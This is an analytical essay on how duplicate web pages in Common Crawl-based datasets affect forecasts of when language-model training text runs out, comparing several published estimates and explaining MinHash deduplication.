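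Alternatively, deduplication could be part of the quality factor. Villalobos and colleagues introduce data quality with two examples of processing that improves models, one of which is deduplication. They define one dataset as better than another of similar size if it produces a better model, and by this standard duplicates are low-quality text. Penedo and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text from each stage of their process. Filtering raised average accuracy on six tests by 1.6 points, from 52.7% to 54.3%, and deduplicating the filtered text raised it by another 1.9 points, to 56.2%.

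The footnote on Marion and colleagues also fits this reading if the "regular methods" that supposedly kept 20% of the data included deduplication. The paper's diagram of its adjustments fits too. It shows only two steps, first discarding low-quality text and then duplicating the rest to represent several epochs. If the diagram includes deduplication at all, it is part of the first step.

Under this reading, the 510 trillion tokens are a raw total that includes duplicates, but the calculation is the same, so the effective stock is still 395 trillion. Using the footnote's 10% as the quality factor, instead of the midpoint of 20%, would reduce the effective stock to about 200 trillion. Using RefinedWeb's overall yield of 9% would reduce it to about 180 trillion. The main objection is that Villalobos and colleagues explicitly define the factor as a share of deduplicated data, so the duplicates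 should be gone before it applies.

The remaining possibility is that the quality factor is a share of deduplicated text, as the paper states, but Villalobos and colleagues multiply it by a stock that still contains duplicates. Correcting the result would then require multiplying it by 1 − d, where d is the duplicate share. If half the text consists of copies, as in RefinedWeb after filtering, the effective stock falls from 395 trillion to about 197 trillion tokens.

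| Reading | Distinct text in the stock | Distinct text of good quality | Effective stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stock is already deduplicated | 510 trillion | 102 trillion | 395 trillion |
| The quality factor includes deduplication | Less than 510 trillion | 102 trillion | 395 trillion |
| A step is missing, and half the text is copies | 255 trillion | 51 trillion | 197 trillion |

The halving in the last row is only a rough correction, because filtering and deduplication often remove the same text. Penedo and colleagues tested both on OSCAR-22.01, another web text collection, whose standard version still contains duplicates. Filtering alone removed 39.8% of the text and deduplication alone removed 60.8%. Together they removed 62.2%, but would have removed 76% if their effects had been independent. The filters therefore kept 60% of the original text but would have kept 96% of the deduplicated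 text. On The Pile, the two together removed slightly more than independence would predict. A quality factor measured on raw text can therefore be badly wrong for deduplicated text, and the direction of the error depends on the collection.

Epoch AI's estimate of 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl did not remove duplicates, since counting addresses cannot remove copies at other addresses. The answer is less clear for the indexed web. Epoch AI evidently meant that stock to be deduplicated, and Google's clustering removes some copies. But Google lets some near-copies through, and the average page length includes menus and other repeated passages. The duplicate share is therefore probably above zero and, counted in whole pages, below the 50% that Penedo and colleagues found in a pool of many crawls. This would put the effective stock somewhere between 200 and 400 trillion tokens, and the projected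 date varies by less than a year across that range.

Villalobos and colleagues explicitly adjusted for duplicates in their estimate of email text, but not in their estimate of web page text. People receive over 300 billion emails a day, or around 100 trillion a year, and many are advertisements and newsletters sent to large numbers of people. They assumed that only 10% of emails are unique and that these contain about 50 words each, which gives 625 trillion tokens. Without the 10% assumption, the figure would be 6,250 trillion. They call the 10% conservative but give no source for it, though readers can substitute another figure because the assumption is stated.

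The two findings behind the later date for high-quality text did not concern duplicates, but they provide another check on the stock. Epoch AI's summary starts from about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and the fivefold increase for filtered web pages brings this to about 50 trillion before any repetition. Allowing for several epochs raises the total to between 100 and 250 trillion, which is less than the effective stock in the summary. The 50 trillion is 10% of the indexed web, the bottom of the paper's range for the quality factor, and almost the same amount as in the reading where half the text is copies.

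## What do other forecasts assume about duplicates?

Most other forecasts start either from the text in Common Crawl or from Epoch AI's estimate for the whole indexed web. Forecasters who start from Common Crawl handle its duplicates in different ways. Those who start from Epoch AI's estimate adopt its treatment of duplicates, usually without mentioning it.

People worried about running out of text before Epoch AI published its first estimate. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in "chinchilla's wild implications" (2022) that training data would soon become a bottleneck for language models. The title refers to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model whose developers found that training sets should grow in step with model size.

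### Copies that stay in the count

In May 2024 the blog Educating Silicon published an estimate of how much text exists in the world. For English web text, it used the size of FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens filtered from Common Crawl's snapshots since 2013. The post estimated that full deduplication would shrink FineWeb by about 75%, to 3 or 4 trillion tokens, but still used 15 trillion in its totals, "since this is what people train on". FineWeb's makers had left many copies in because they found that models trained on fully deduplicated data did worse.

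That is a fair reason when the comparison is with a training set. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, and if its data contained copies at the same rate as FineWeb, the ratio between the two would be right. It is a weaker reason for the rest of the post, which mostly counts distinct works. The author concedes that the smaller number is more comparable to the others. Every unique book, for example, comes to 21 trillion tokens, based on about 180 million titles of 90,000 words each. Using the smaller figure for FineWeb changes the comparison a good deal:

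| Source | Tokens | Size relative to FineWeb with copies (15 trillion) | Size relative to FineWeb without copies (3 to 4 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unique book | 21 trillion | 1.4 | 5.3 to 7 |
| Google's scanned books | 4.8 trillion | 0.3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Academic articles | 1 trillion | 0.07 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| Public code | 0.78 trillion | 0.05 | 0.2 to 0.26 |

Google's scanned books alone would contain more text than the deduplicated FineWeb.

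The author does remove copies elsewhere in the post. For Weibo, a Chinese social network, the author cites 1.2 posts per user per day, or 0.85 without reposts, and the total of 29 trillion words fits the lower rate. For email, the author reduces 45 billion non-spam messages a day to 11 billion, because the statistics count a message once for each recipient. This fourfold reduction is about as large as the one the author left out for FineWeb.

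The 15 trillion tokens are also the basis for larger estimates. Since 45% of Common Crawl is in English, the author infers that it holds another 18 trillion tokens of similar quality in other languages. The author guesses that English web pages outside Common Crawl hold another 30 to 75 trillion tokens, two to five times the size of FineWeb. The post's overall limits are 40 to 90 trillion tokens for English and 100 to 200 trillion for all languages.

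How much these totals shrink depends on whether the pages outside Common Crawl are copied as often as those inside it:

| Total | As published | Copies removed from Common Crawl only | Three quarters removed throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 to 90 trillion | about 30 to 80 trillion | about 10 to 22 trillion |
| All languages | 100 to 200 trillion | about 75 to 175 trillion | 25 to 50 trillion |

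The last column is probably somewhat too low, because the totals include some sources other than web pages. The middle column is probably too high, because mirrors and syndicated articles exist outside Common Crawl too. The author calls the reasoning behind the figure for pages outside Common Crawl "extremely crude", so there is little basis for a more exact correction.

The choice of column could change the post's conclusion. The author observes that each generation of models has needed about ten times as much data as the last, so developers might build GPT-5 mostly by collecting more text, while GPT-6 would require synthetic data (text written by models) or some other new idea. The post puts GPT-4's training set at 6.5 trillion tokens, which means GPT-5 would need about 65 trillion. The published total for all languages covers that, but 25 to 50 trillion does not. With the smaller total,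 GPT-5 would already need synthetic data, unless GPT-4's 6.5 trillion tokens also contained many copies.

### What is left of Common Crawl

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compares Llama 3's training data with a deduplicated stock of web text. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he puts raw Common Crawl at more than 100 trillion tokens and writes that "a relatively simple deduplication" leaves 30 trillion. Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion, so he concludes that it was already using "basically all the data".

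Deduplication alone doesn't support Aschenbrenner's conclusion, because 30 trillion tokens is still twice Llama 3's training set. He also mentions spam, and his conclusion holds if about half of the deduplicated text is spam or otherwise useless. Applying Epoch AI's quality factor of 10% to 40% to the 30 trillion tokens would leave 3 to 12 trillion, less than Llama 3 used. Meta evidently considered 15 trillion tokens worth training on, so it must have applied a looser standard, kept some copies or found text elsewhere.

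"All the data" here means all of Common Crawl, so text could well come from other sources. Educating Silicon at first assumed that the archive held most of the useful text in ordinary web pages, but added a correction after several readers disagreed. Common Crawl also misses PDF files, pages behind a login and dynamically built pages.

By Epoch AI's estimates, the indexed web is about four times as large as Common Crawl. If copies are equally common in both, simple deduplication would leave about 120 trillion tokens on the indexed web, or eight times Llama 3's training set. Using Common Crawl instead of the indexed web therefore lowers Aschenbrenner's estimate of the stock by a factor of about four, slightly more than the factor of 3.3 from removing duplicates.

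Forecasters also disagree about how much text Common Crawl holds before deduplication. Aschenbrenner and Educating Silicon use a rough lower limit of 100 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues give 130 trillion, counting each web address once. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, cites a raw pool of 240 trillion in *What o3 becomes by 2028* (2024).

These differences make it hard to apply one forecast's duplicate share to another. If 30 trillion tokens remain after deduplication, then 70% of a 100-trillion-token pool was removed, or 87.5% of a 240-trillion-token pool. Applying the 87.5% to Epoch AI's 130 trillion would remove many copies twice, since that count already excludes repeat visits. Comparing the amounts of text that remain is safer. The 30 trillion figure probably comes from RedPajama-V2, since Nesov lists that open dataset, built from Common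 Crawl, at 30 trillion tokens.

Aschenbrenner doesn't multiply his 30 trillion tokens to allow for repeated training, so he avoids counting repetition twice. He mentions that data can be repeated, and cites research that found almost no further benefit after 16 epochs. Epoch AI's allowance of three to five times would raise his stock to between 90 and 150 trillion tokens, six to ten times Llama 3's training set. It would then be hard to describe that training set as basically all the data, although most of the larger stock would come from repeated training on the same pages.

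He gives no exhaustion date. He treats the "data wall" as a source of uncertainty in a forecast of rapid progress, and thinks developers may get past it with synthetic data or with methods that learn more from each text.

### Round stocks and repeated passes

Nesov approaches the problem from the other side and asks how much computing power the available text could absorb. The calculation uses a standard approximation:

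C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens the model reads, including repeats. Under the scaling laws Nesov uses, the best N rises roughly in proportion to D. If D halves, N halves too, and C falls to a quarter.

In *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, Nesov assumes 100 trillion tokens of useful natural text. Training on them 20 times gives 2,000 trillion tokens. At an estimated 150 tokens per parameter, the best model for that much data has about 13 trillion parameters. Training it takes 1.6 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as the original GPT-4. Nesov estimates that the hardware would cost about $800 billion at the prices of the time.

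Nesov's post does not discuss duplicates, although its definition of useful text should exclude most of them. Useful text includes only tokens that would help a model more than another repetition of better tokens. A second copy of an article is a repetition, so it should rarely qualify. But Nesov assumed the 100 trillion figure instead of counting tokens, so nobody can check whether it includes copies.

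If the stock includes duplicates, the compute estimate is too high by a larger factor than the stock is. If half the text is duplicates, the compute limit falls from 1.6 × 10^29 to 4 × 10^28 operations. If three quarters is, as in FineWeb, the limit falls to 10^28, one sixteenth of the original.

Two months later, in *What o3 becomes by 2028*, Nesov guessed that at least 50 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in the raw Common Crawl pool are "not completely useless". Training on these five times would support a run of 6 × 10^27 operations, the scale Nesov expected from the large training systems then under construction. Training on them 15 times would support 5 × 10^28, with some loss of quality.

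Fifty trillion tokens is 21% of the pool, close to the middle of Epoch AI's range for the quality factor. But Epoch AI defines its factor as a share of deduplicated text, while Nesov's pool is raw, so Nesov's cut to 21% has to remove copies as well as spam. It probably doesn't remove all of them, because 50 trillion tokens is more than the 30 trillion that Aschenbrenner reports after simple deduplication, and his figure still includes spam. Nesov's post also points out that there is a lot of text outside Common Crawl, which leaves some room for error. With 30 trillion tokens instead of 50 trillion, five passes would support about 2 × 10^27 operations, roughly a third of the published limit.

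Copies would also use up some of the repetitions that Nesov counts on. The post relies on research in which repeating data five times did little harm and repeating it 15 times was still useful. If every text in the 50 trillion tokens appeared twice, 15 passes would expose the model to each text 30 times, well beyond that range.

The most recent of the three posts, Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), describes its data as unique. It assumes up to 200 trillion tokens of "unique pretraining data", perhaps half of it text, and gives no derivation. Nesov then compares this stock with the amount of data that the largest models would ideally use:

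| Year of model | Tokens wanted | Ratio to 200 trillion | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 160 trillion | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2027 | 350 trillion | 1.75 | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 900 trillion | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 2031 | 3,000 trillion | 15 | 3.9 |

Nesov assumes that developers would make up half of the shortfall (on a logarithmic scale) by repeating data and half by building larger models than they otherwise would, so the number of passes is the square root of the shortfall.

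This forecast is much less sensitive to duplicates than the earlier two. If half of the text were copies, the stock would fall from 200 to 150 trillion tokens, because only half of the stock is text. The shortfall in 2031 would rise from 15-fold to 20-fold, and the number of passes from 3.9 to 4.5. If three quarters of the text were copies, developers would need 4.9 passes. In the discussion below the post, Nesov considers the rule plausible for up to four or five passes, so the forecast would only just hold. The shortage would start in 2026 instead of 2027.

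One reader objected that nobody outside the leading companies knows how much data they have, and that it could include a lot of code and other material collected from their users. If so, the figure of 200 trillion tokens could be too low for reasons unrelated to web pages.

Across the three posts, Nesov's assumptions about repetition vary more than his estimates of the text stock. He puts the stock at 100 trillion tokens, then at least 50 trillion, then about 100 trillion, and the maximum number of passes at 20, then 15, then about four. Halving the stock to account for duplicates would change it by as much as his stock estimates differ, but that is a smaller change than the drop in how often he expects developers to reuse the text.

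### Forecasts that reuse Epoch AI's stock

The 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, made headlines with Epoch AI's prediction that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of that year. Quach (2024) reported this for the news site Semafor in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* The date matches Epoch AI's first forecast, from 2022, in which Villalobos and colleagues gave median dates of early to mid-2024 for running out of high-quality text. The prediction therefore relied on a stock that Epoch AI had estimated without a step for removing copies.

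Epoch AI was already revising the forecast when the Index came out. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, told Quach that there would still be enough public text "five or six years from now". He explained that Epoch AI had become less sure that developers needed to train only on carefully edited text.

Epoch AI then used the revised stock as the starting point for its broader forecasts. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) puts the indexed web at 500 trillion tokens, about 30 times the largest known training set. If computing power grows fourfold a year and developers scale data with its square root, training sets will double each year and grow thirtyfold in about five years, reaching the size of the indexed web in 2029.

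The report's lower figure, for existing collections such as Common Crawl, is 100 trillion tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the report's description of its 500 trillion figure as "after deduplication". Aschenbrenner's simple deduplication of Common Crawl leaves less than a third of 100 trillion tokens. The lower figure is closer to Epoch AI's earlier count of unique web addresses, which includes copies of the same text at different addresses.

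The report's worked example for the high end of its combined text, image and video estimate discards 80% of the data for poor quality and then allows ten epochs. It justifies the 80% by noting that FineWeb's makers discarded about 85% of their tokens. The example has no separate discount for duplicates, although full deduplication would shrink FineWeb itself by another three quarters, according to Educating Silicon.

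Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) puts the stock of public human-written text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. Its data chapter makes no duplicate adjustment of its own. The range matches the 90% interval that Villalobos and colleagues (2024) gave for the effective stock, so it very likely comes from their paper. *AI in 2030* presents the range as the stock of text, although the effective stock already allows for several epochs of training.

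According to the same report, training sets have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, and developers could use up the stock before 2030. That date is consistent with the growth rate, since training sets that started from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 would reach 100 trillion in early 2026 and 1,000 trillion in the summer of 2028. Epoch AI also gives a reason to expect slower growth, since developers are putting more of their computing power into reasoning training, which uses much less human-written text.

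Stanford's 2026 AI Index returns to data exhaustion, which it calls "peak data". According to Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter*, the Index cites projections that high-quality human text could run out between 2026 and 2032. Those years match the bounds of Epoch AI's 80% interval from 2024, so the projections almost certainly come from that forecast and share its uncertain treatment of duplicates.

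The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, also warns that shortages of data or energy could slow progress by 2030, according to its summary as reproduced in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026). This warning is general and does not depend on any particular count of web text.

The agreement between several reports on the same dates is weak evidence that the dates are right, because the AI Index and Epoch AI's later reports all draw on Epoch AI's estimates. An error in how those estimates treat duplicates would affect all of them. Educating Silicon and Aschenbrenner provide more independent checks, though both rely on datasets built from Common Crawl.

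| Forecast | Stock of text | Treatment of duplicates | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating Silicon, 2024 | 100 to 200 trillion tokens of high-quality public text | Keeps copies in web text, removes them from email and Weibo posts | More collection may suffice for GPT-5, but GPT-6 needs synthetic data or other new ideas |
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | 30 trillion tokens in Common Crawl | Removes copies by simple deduplication | Llama 3 already used nearly all of it |
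| *Musings on Text Data Wall*, 2024 | 100 trillion tokens, supposed | None stated | Text supports about 1.6 × 10^29 operations with 20 passes |
| *What o3 becomes by 2028*, 2024 | At least 50 trillion useful tokens from a raw pool of 240 trillion | No separate discount | No serious obstacle before 6 × 10^27 operations |
| *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, 2026 | Up to 200 trillion tokens, perhaps half of them text | Calls the data unique, without a derivation | Shortage from 2027, reaching 15 times by 2031 |
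| AI Index 2024, as reported by Quach | Epoch AI's 2022 stock | Inherited | Text could run out by the end of 2024 |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web | Describes the stock as deduplicated | Data wall in about five years |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens | Very likely inherited from the 2024 effective stock | Developers could use it all before 2030 |
| AI Index 2026, as reported by Data Stewards | Very likely Epoch AI's 2024 stock | Inherited | Text could run out between 2026 and 2032 |

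## How much web text is left under lenient and strict deduplication?

Deduplication removes a quarter of the text in collections built from Common Crawl when it deletes only identical texts within one snapshot, and nine tenths when it deletes near-copies across the whole archive. Most of the difference comes from the crawler's return visits to the same pages, which inflate only some forecasters' estimates of the stock.

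### From repeated addresses to repeated meanings

Developers use six main rules, listed here roughly from lenient to strict:

- Keep one capture of each web address.
- Keep one copy of each identical text. A program finds these by comparing hashes, short codes like Common Crawl's digests.
- Keep one text from each group of near-copies within a snapshot.
- Keep one text from each group of near-copies across all snapshots. This also catches a page that the crawler saved in several years with small changes.
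- Delete repeated passages, such as menus and legal notices, and keep the rest of each page.
- Keep one text from each group with the same meaning, even if the texts share few words.

The order is only approximate. Keeping one capture per URL across the whole archive can cut more text than removing near-copies within individual snapshots, because the crawler often returns to the same pages.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

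A program can't compare every page with every other, because ten billion pages form 50 billion billion pairs. Most developers use MinHash, a method that Andrei Broder published in 1997. It gives each page a short signature, and similar pages are likely to have partly matching signatures. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they used it to build FineWeb, the English dataset from the company Hugging Face:

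1. The program splits each page into overlapping sequences of five words. "The river rose overnight and flooded" contains two, one starting at "the" and one at "river".
2. The similarity s of two pages is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two pages together.
3. A hash function turns every sequence into a number that looks random, and the program records the smallest number for each page. The smallest number overall is equally likely to come from any of the sequences, so the two pages have the same smallest number with probability s.
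4. The program repeats this with 112 different hash functions, which gives each page a signature of 112 numbers.
5. It divides the signature into 14 bands of 8 numbers. Two pages match if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band.

All the numbers in a given band agree with probability s^8, so the chance that at least one of the 14 bands agrees is:

P = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Suppose two newspapers print 500-word versions of the flood report that differ in eleven scattered words. Each version has 496 five-word sequences. Each changed word alters five of them, so the versions share 441 sequences and each has 55 of its own. Their similarity is 441 / 551, or 0.80. Each band then agrees with probability 0.8^8 = 0.168, and all 14 bands fail with probability 0.832^14 = 0.076. The program therefore has a 92% chance of matching the two versions, compared with 5% for two pages with a similarity of 0.5.

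The program then groups matching pages into clusters and keeps one random page from each. If pages A and B both match page C, all three belong to one cluster even if A and B don't match each other. A long chain of small edits can therefore put pages that have little in common in the same cluster.

Other developers choose different settings. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, removed identical texts across 101 snapshots but looked for near-copies only within each one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's paper on its open language models, describes a search for near-copies across snapshots. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a search that also crosses snapshots but demands closer matches. The same formula gives the chance of a match under each setting:

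| Corpus | Bands × numbers per band | Similarity 0.7 | Similarity 0.8 | Similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 14 × 8 | 56% | 92% | over 99% |
| Essential-Web | 14 × 9 | 44% | 87% | over 99% |
| *Olmo 3* | 26 × 11 | 41% | 90% | over 99% |
| Japanese corpus | 40 × 20 | 3% | 37% | 99% |

The paper on the Japanese corpus gives a 92.5% chance of detecting a pair with a similarity of 0.9, but the formula yields that figure for 20 bands, not 40. With either number of bands, the corpus's deduplication would usually keep both versions of the flood report, while FineWeb's would almost always drop one. Two datasets can therefore both be described as free of near-duplicates and still contain different amounts of copied text.

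### Identical texts in RedPajama-V2

Several forecasts take their figure of 30 trillion tokens from RedPajama-V2, an open dataset. Weber, Fu and colleagues (*RedPajama*, 2024) built it from 84 snapshots dating from 2014 to 2023, keeping pages in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The full collection contains 123.7 trillion tokens. They sorted the pages by how closely the language resembled Wikipedia's, and reported deduplicated totals only for the more similar pages, which they call "head" and "middle". Removing identical texts reduced these pages from 50.7 to 30.4 trillion tokens, a 40% reduction. English text shrank by 45%, and text in the other four languages combined shrank by about 27%.

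Aschenbrenner claims that simple deduplication reduces more than 100 trillion tokens to 30 trillion. If his 30 trillion comes from RedPajama-V2, most of that reduction came from setting aside the worst pages, which removed 73 trillion tokens. Deduplication removed another 20 trillion, or 40% of what remained, well below the 70% that his two totals suggest.

The 40% figure is probably too low even as an estimate of exact duplicates. Weber and colleagues computed the hashes from Common Crawl's ready-made text files, so an unchanged article with a new advertisement beside it counted as a new text. To save memory, they stored the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact record that wrongly flags about 1% of new texts as duplicates, but this error is much smaller than the undercount.

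Deduplication removed 37% of the dataset's documents and 40% of its tokens, so the share of pages removed was close to the share of text removed. On average, the copies were only slightly longer than the typical page.

### FineWeb's experiment

Penedo and colleagues first tried strict deduplication, which they expected to produce the best training data. After they removed adult sites, non-English pages and obvious junk from 96 snapshots, 36 trillion tokens were left. They then worked backwards from the newest snapshot, dated late 2023, and discarded every page that matched one in a newer snapshot. This left only 4 trillion tokens, and the oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text.

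To test the result, they trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens sampled from each version of the data and compared the models' scores on standard tests. The model trained on strictly deduplicated text did little better than one trained on text with all its copies, and much worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

The researchers then examined a snapshot from late 2013. The strict process had kept 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on the kept text and another on the removed text. The model trained on the removed text did better. When the researchers looked through the kept text, they found more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages than in the removed text.

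The order of the comparison probably explains much of this. A good page that stays online for years also appears in newer snapshots, so deduplication removes the copy in the old one. The old snapshot keeps mainly pages that later crawls didn't find, and many of those were junk. The good pages are still among the 4 trillion tokens, but each counts only once, the same as a spam page that appeared only in 2013.

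Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on them performed as well as models trained on RefinedWeb. They suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing copies in clusters of hundreds of thousands, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

They also tried four lighter ways of removing copies across snapshots, starting from the 20 trillion tokens:

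| Rule | Tokens left | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| One page per address | 5.6 trillion | 71.5% |
| One copy of each line | 4.4 trillion | 77.8% |
| One copy of each run of three lines, ignoring differences in numbers | 3.7 trillion | 80.9% |
| One copy of each line of ten or more words, then dropping very short pages | 2.9 trillion | 85% |

Models trained on any of the four were worse than those trained on the 20 trillion tokens, so the researchers kept the lenient version. Further quality filters reduced it to the published 15 trillion tokens. If the published text contains copies at the same rate as the 20 trillion tokens, about 3 trillion of its tokens are distinct, which is the lower end of Educating Silicon's estimate.

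The researchers point out a weakness in their experiment. They simulated an extreme case in which 100 snapshots of 200 billion tokens each are exact copies of one another. A sample of 350 billion tokens would contain each page fewer than two times on average, but the full 20 trillion tokens would contain each page 100 times. The experiment therefore supports the lenient version for short training runs but doesn't show whether it is better for a run that uses the whole dataset.

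A larger test has since given a similar result. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained 30-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb. Removing near-copies across the whole dataset lowered the average score slightly, from 51.9 to 51.5. These models read 295 billion tokens, so the test has the same weakness. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor, compromised by removing near-copies across all snapshots in each language but recording the size of every cluster, so that developers could put some copies back.

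The copies are still duplicates, regardless of which version trains the better model. Removing near-copies under FineWeb's own matching rule reduces the 20 trillion tokens to about 4 trillion.

Old snapshots also shrink in other datasets that keep the newest copy. In the Japanese corpus, less than 40% of pages from before February 2023 survived, and less than 20% of those from around 2020. Counting forward from the oldest crawl reverses the pattern. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a paper on an archive of German academic websites, reports that 92% of the web-page text in the February 2013 crawl was new to the archive, compared with 41% in June 2025. Because a single snapshot's survival rate depends on whether the developer starts from the newest or the oldest crawl, only the total is useful to a forecaster.

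### Unique text in three training datasets

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong et al., 2024) estimates how much text would remain in three popular English datasets, FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-Edu-2 and DCLM, after removing near-copies across all snapshots. FineWeb-Edu-2 is a version of FineWeb-Edu with a looser quality standard, and DCLM is another heavily filtered selection from Common Crawl.

| Dataset | Total tokens | Unique tokens | Duplicate share |
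|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu-2 | 5.4 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 80% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 85% |
| DCLM | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 74% |

The developers of all three had already removed some near-copies, so these shares describe only the text left after lenient deduplication. The FineWeb-Edu figures match FineWeb's own reduction from 20 to 4 trillion tokens, also 80%. Wang and colleagues removed a similar share, 84%, when they reduced their copy of FineWeb-Edu from 6.28 to 1.01 trillion tokens.

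Su and colleagues also built a dataset from 99 Common Crawl snapshots. It contains 4.4 trillion tokens of distinct English web text, plus 1.9 trillion that a language model generated by rephrasing that text. FineWeb's strict version has 4 trillion tokens. The two teams used different text-extraction software and filters, so the similar totals are good evidence that strict deduplication leaves roughly 4 trillion tokens of usable English text in Common Crawl.

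### Both counts in one corpus

*Olmo 3* reports lenient and strict counts for the same recent collection. The researchers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots, the last from December 2024. Quality and language filters left 38.7 billion, which they then deduplicated in stages:

| Stage | Documents left | Removed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 38.7 billion | |
| Identical texts within each snapshot | about 29.4 billion | 24% |
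| Identical texts across all snapshots | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| Near-copies | 9.8 billion | 75% |
| Repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 75% |

The last stage hardly changed the number of documents, but it deleted 14% of the remaining text. If the surviving documents are of average length, all four stages together removed about 78% of the text.

Identical texts in different snapshots account for the largest drop, although Common Crawl's digests hardly overlap between snapshots. Common Crawl compares two snapshots at a time, while the Olmo researchers pooled 104. They also hashed the extracted text, so a new advertisement beside an unchanged article usually didn't change the hash.

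The 75% figure probably undercounts near-copies. To make the search manageable, the researchers divided the documents into 32 parts and searched for near-copies only within each part. If they assigned documents at random, two near-copies had a 3% chance of being in the same part. Of a hundred near-copies of one document, about 31 would survive, roughly one per part. This helps explain why FineWeb's search across the whole archive removed 89%, and why the Olmo web pool, at 8 trillion tokens, is about twice as large as FineWeb's strict version.

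The choice of deduplication rule can change the estimated supply of text in a smaller language such as Tamil. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, points out that most public Tamil datasets come from the same few crawls, so adding them up counts many pages several times. An earlier estimate based on exact matches put the supply at 45 billion tokens. After searching for near-copies, the developers had 16 to 19 billion. The search removed only 30% of the documents, so part of the drop must have other causes.

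### Repeated passages and shared meanings

After removing near-copies of whole documents from FineWeb-Edu, Wang and colleagues found that only 54% of the remaining text was in lines that occurred once in the dataset. When they split the text into sentences instead, only 43% was in sentences that occurred once. The most frequent repeats were templates, menus, copyright notices and advertisements, but passages that occurred only a few times included ordinary paragraphs and quotations.

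Deduplication removes less text than these figures suggest because it keeps one copy of each passage. Keeping a single copy reduced the dataset from 1.01 to 0.80 trillion tokens, or by 21%. A more common method reduced it by only 7%, using a suffix array, which is a sorted index that places identical passages next to each other. Indexing the whole dataset would take too much computing power, so developers index each part separately and miss passages repeated across parts. The Olmo researchers' search for near-copies has the same limitation.

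The strictest rule compares texts by meaning. SemDeDup, the best-known method, represents each text's content as a list of numbers and removes texts whose lists are very close. *D4* (2023) reports that SemDeDup and an aggressive form of MinHash gave comparable results on C4, an older web dataset, when each selected the same amount of data. This suggests that the two methods remove much the same text. None of the unique-text counts above used a same-meaning rule, so there is no good basis for adding one to a forecast.

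### Three duplicate shares for a forecast

These measurements support a low, a middle and a high share:

| Duplicate share | Copies it covers | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 25% | Identical texts in one snapshot | 24% of documents in *Olmo 3* |
| Middle: 50% | Near-copies and repeated passages in one snapshot | FineWeb's 44%, then 14% of the rest |
| High: 90% | Near-copies across all snapshots | FineWeb's 89% |

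For the middle share, deduplication cut FineWeb from 36 to 20 trillion tokens, leaving 56% of the text. Removing repeated passages at the 14% rate reported in *Olmo 3* would lower that to 48% of the original. The 14% rate comes from a collection from which near-copies across snapshots had already been removed, so it may not be exact for a single snapshot.

A recent corpus falls between the low and middle shares. *FLUX* (2026) describes a dataset built from two late-2025 snapshots, which its developers filtered and then deduplicated together. The text shrank by 34%, from 602 to 398 billion tokens.

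The right share to remove depends on what the forecaster counted. The high share suits a stock that includes every capture in the archive, such as the raw pool of 240 trillion tokens that Nesov cites. The low and middle shares suit a search engine's index, which holds one version of each page. Google has already merged many copies in its index, so the share there could also be below 25%. Applying 90% to Google's index would test an extreme case.

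Epoch AI's figure of 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl counts each address once, so it needs a separate duplicate share, which can be roughly estimated from FineWeb's figures. Keeping one page per address removed 71.5% of the 20 trillion tokens, almost exactly the share of repeat captures in Nagel's 2023 count of the archive. The same cut would reduce the original 36 trillion to about 10 trillion. Strict deduplication leaves 4 trillion, so about 60% of the text at unique addresses would be copies of text at other addresses.

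### Return visits inflate the archive's share

Common Crawl's pool contains far more copies than the web does on any one day because it keeps every capture of a page, while a search engine replaces the old capture with the new one.

In FineWeb, going from lenient to strict deduplication removed 16 trillion tokens. Keeping one page per address, without comparing the text, removed 14.4 trillion, or 90% as much. Most of the gap between the middle and high shares therefore comes from the archive storing the same address more than once, and a forecaster shouldn't deduct that part from a count of pages on a single date.

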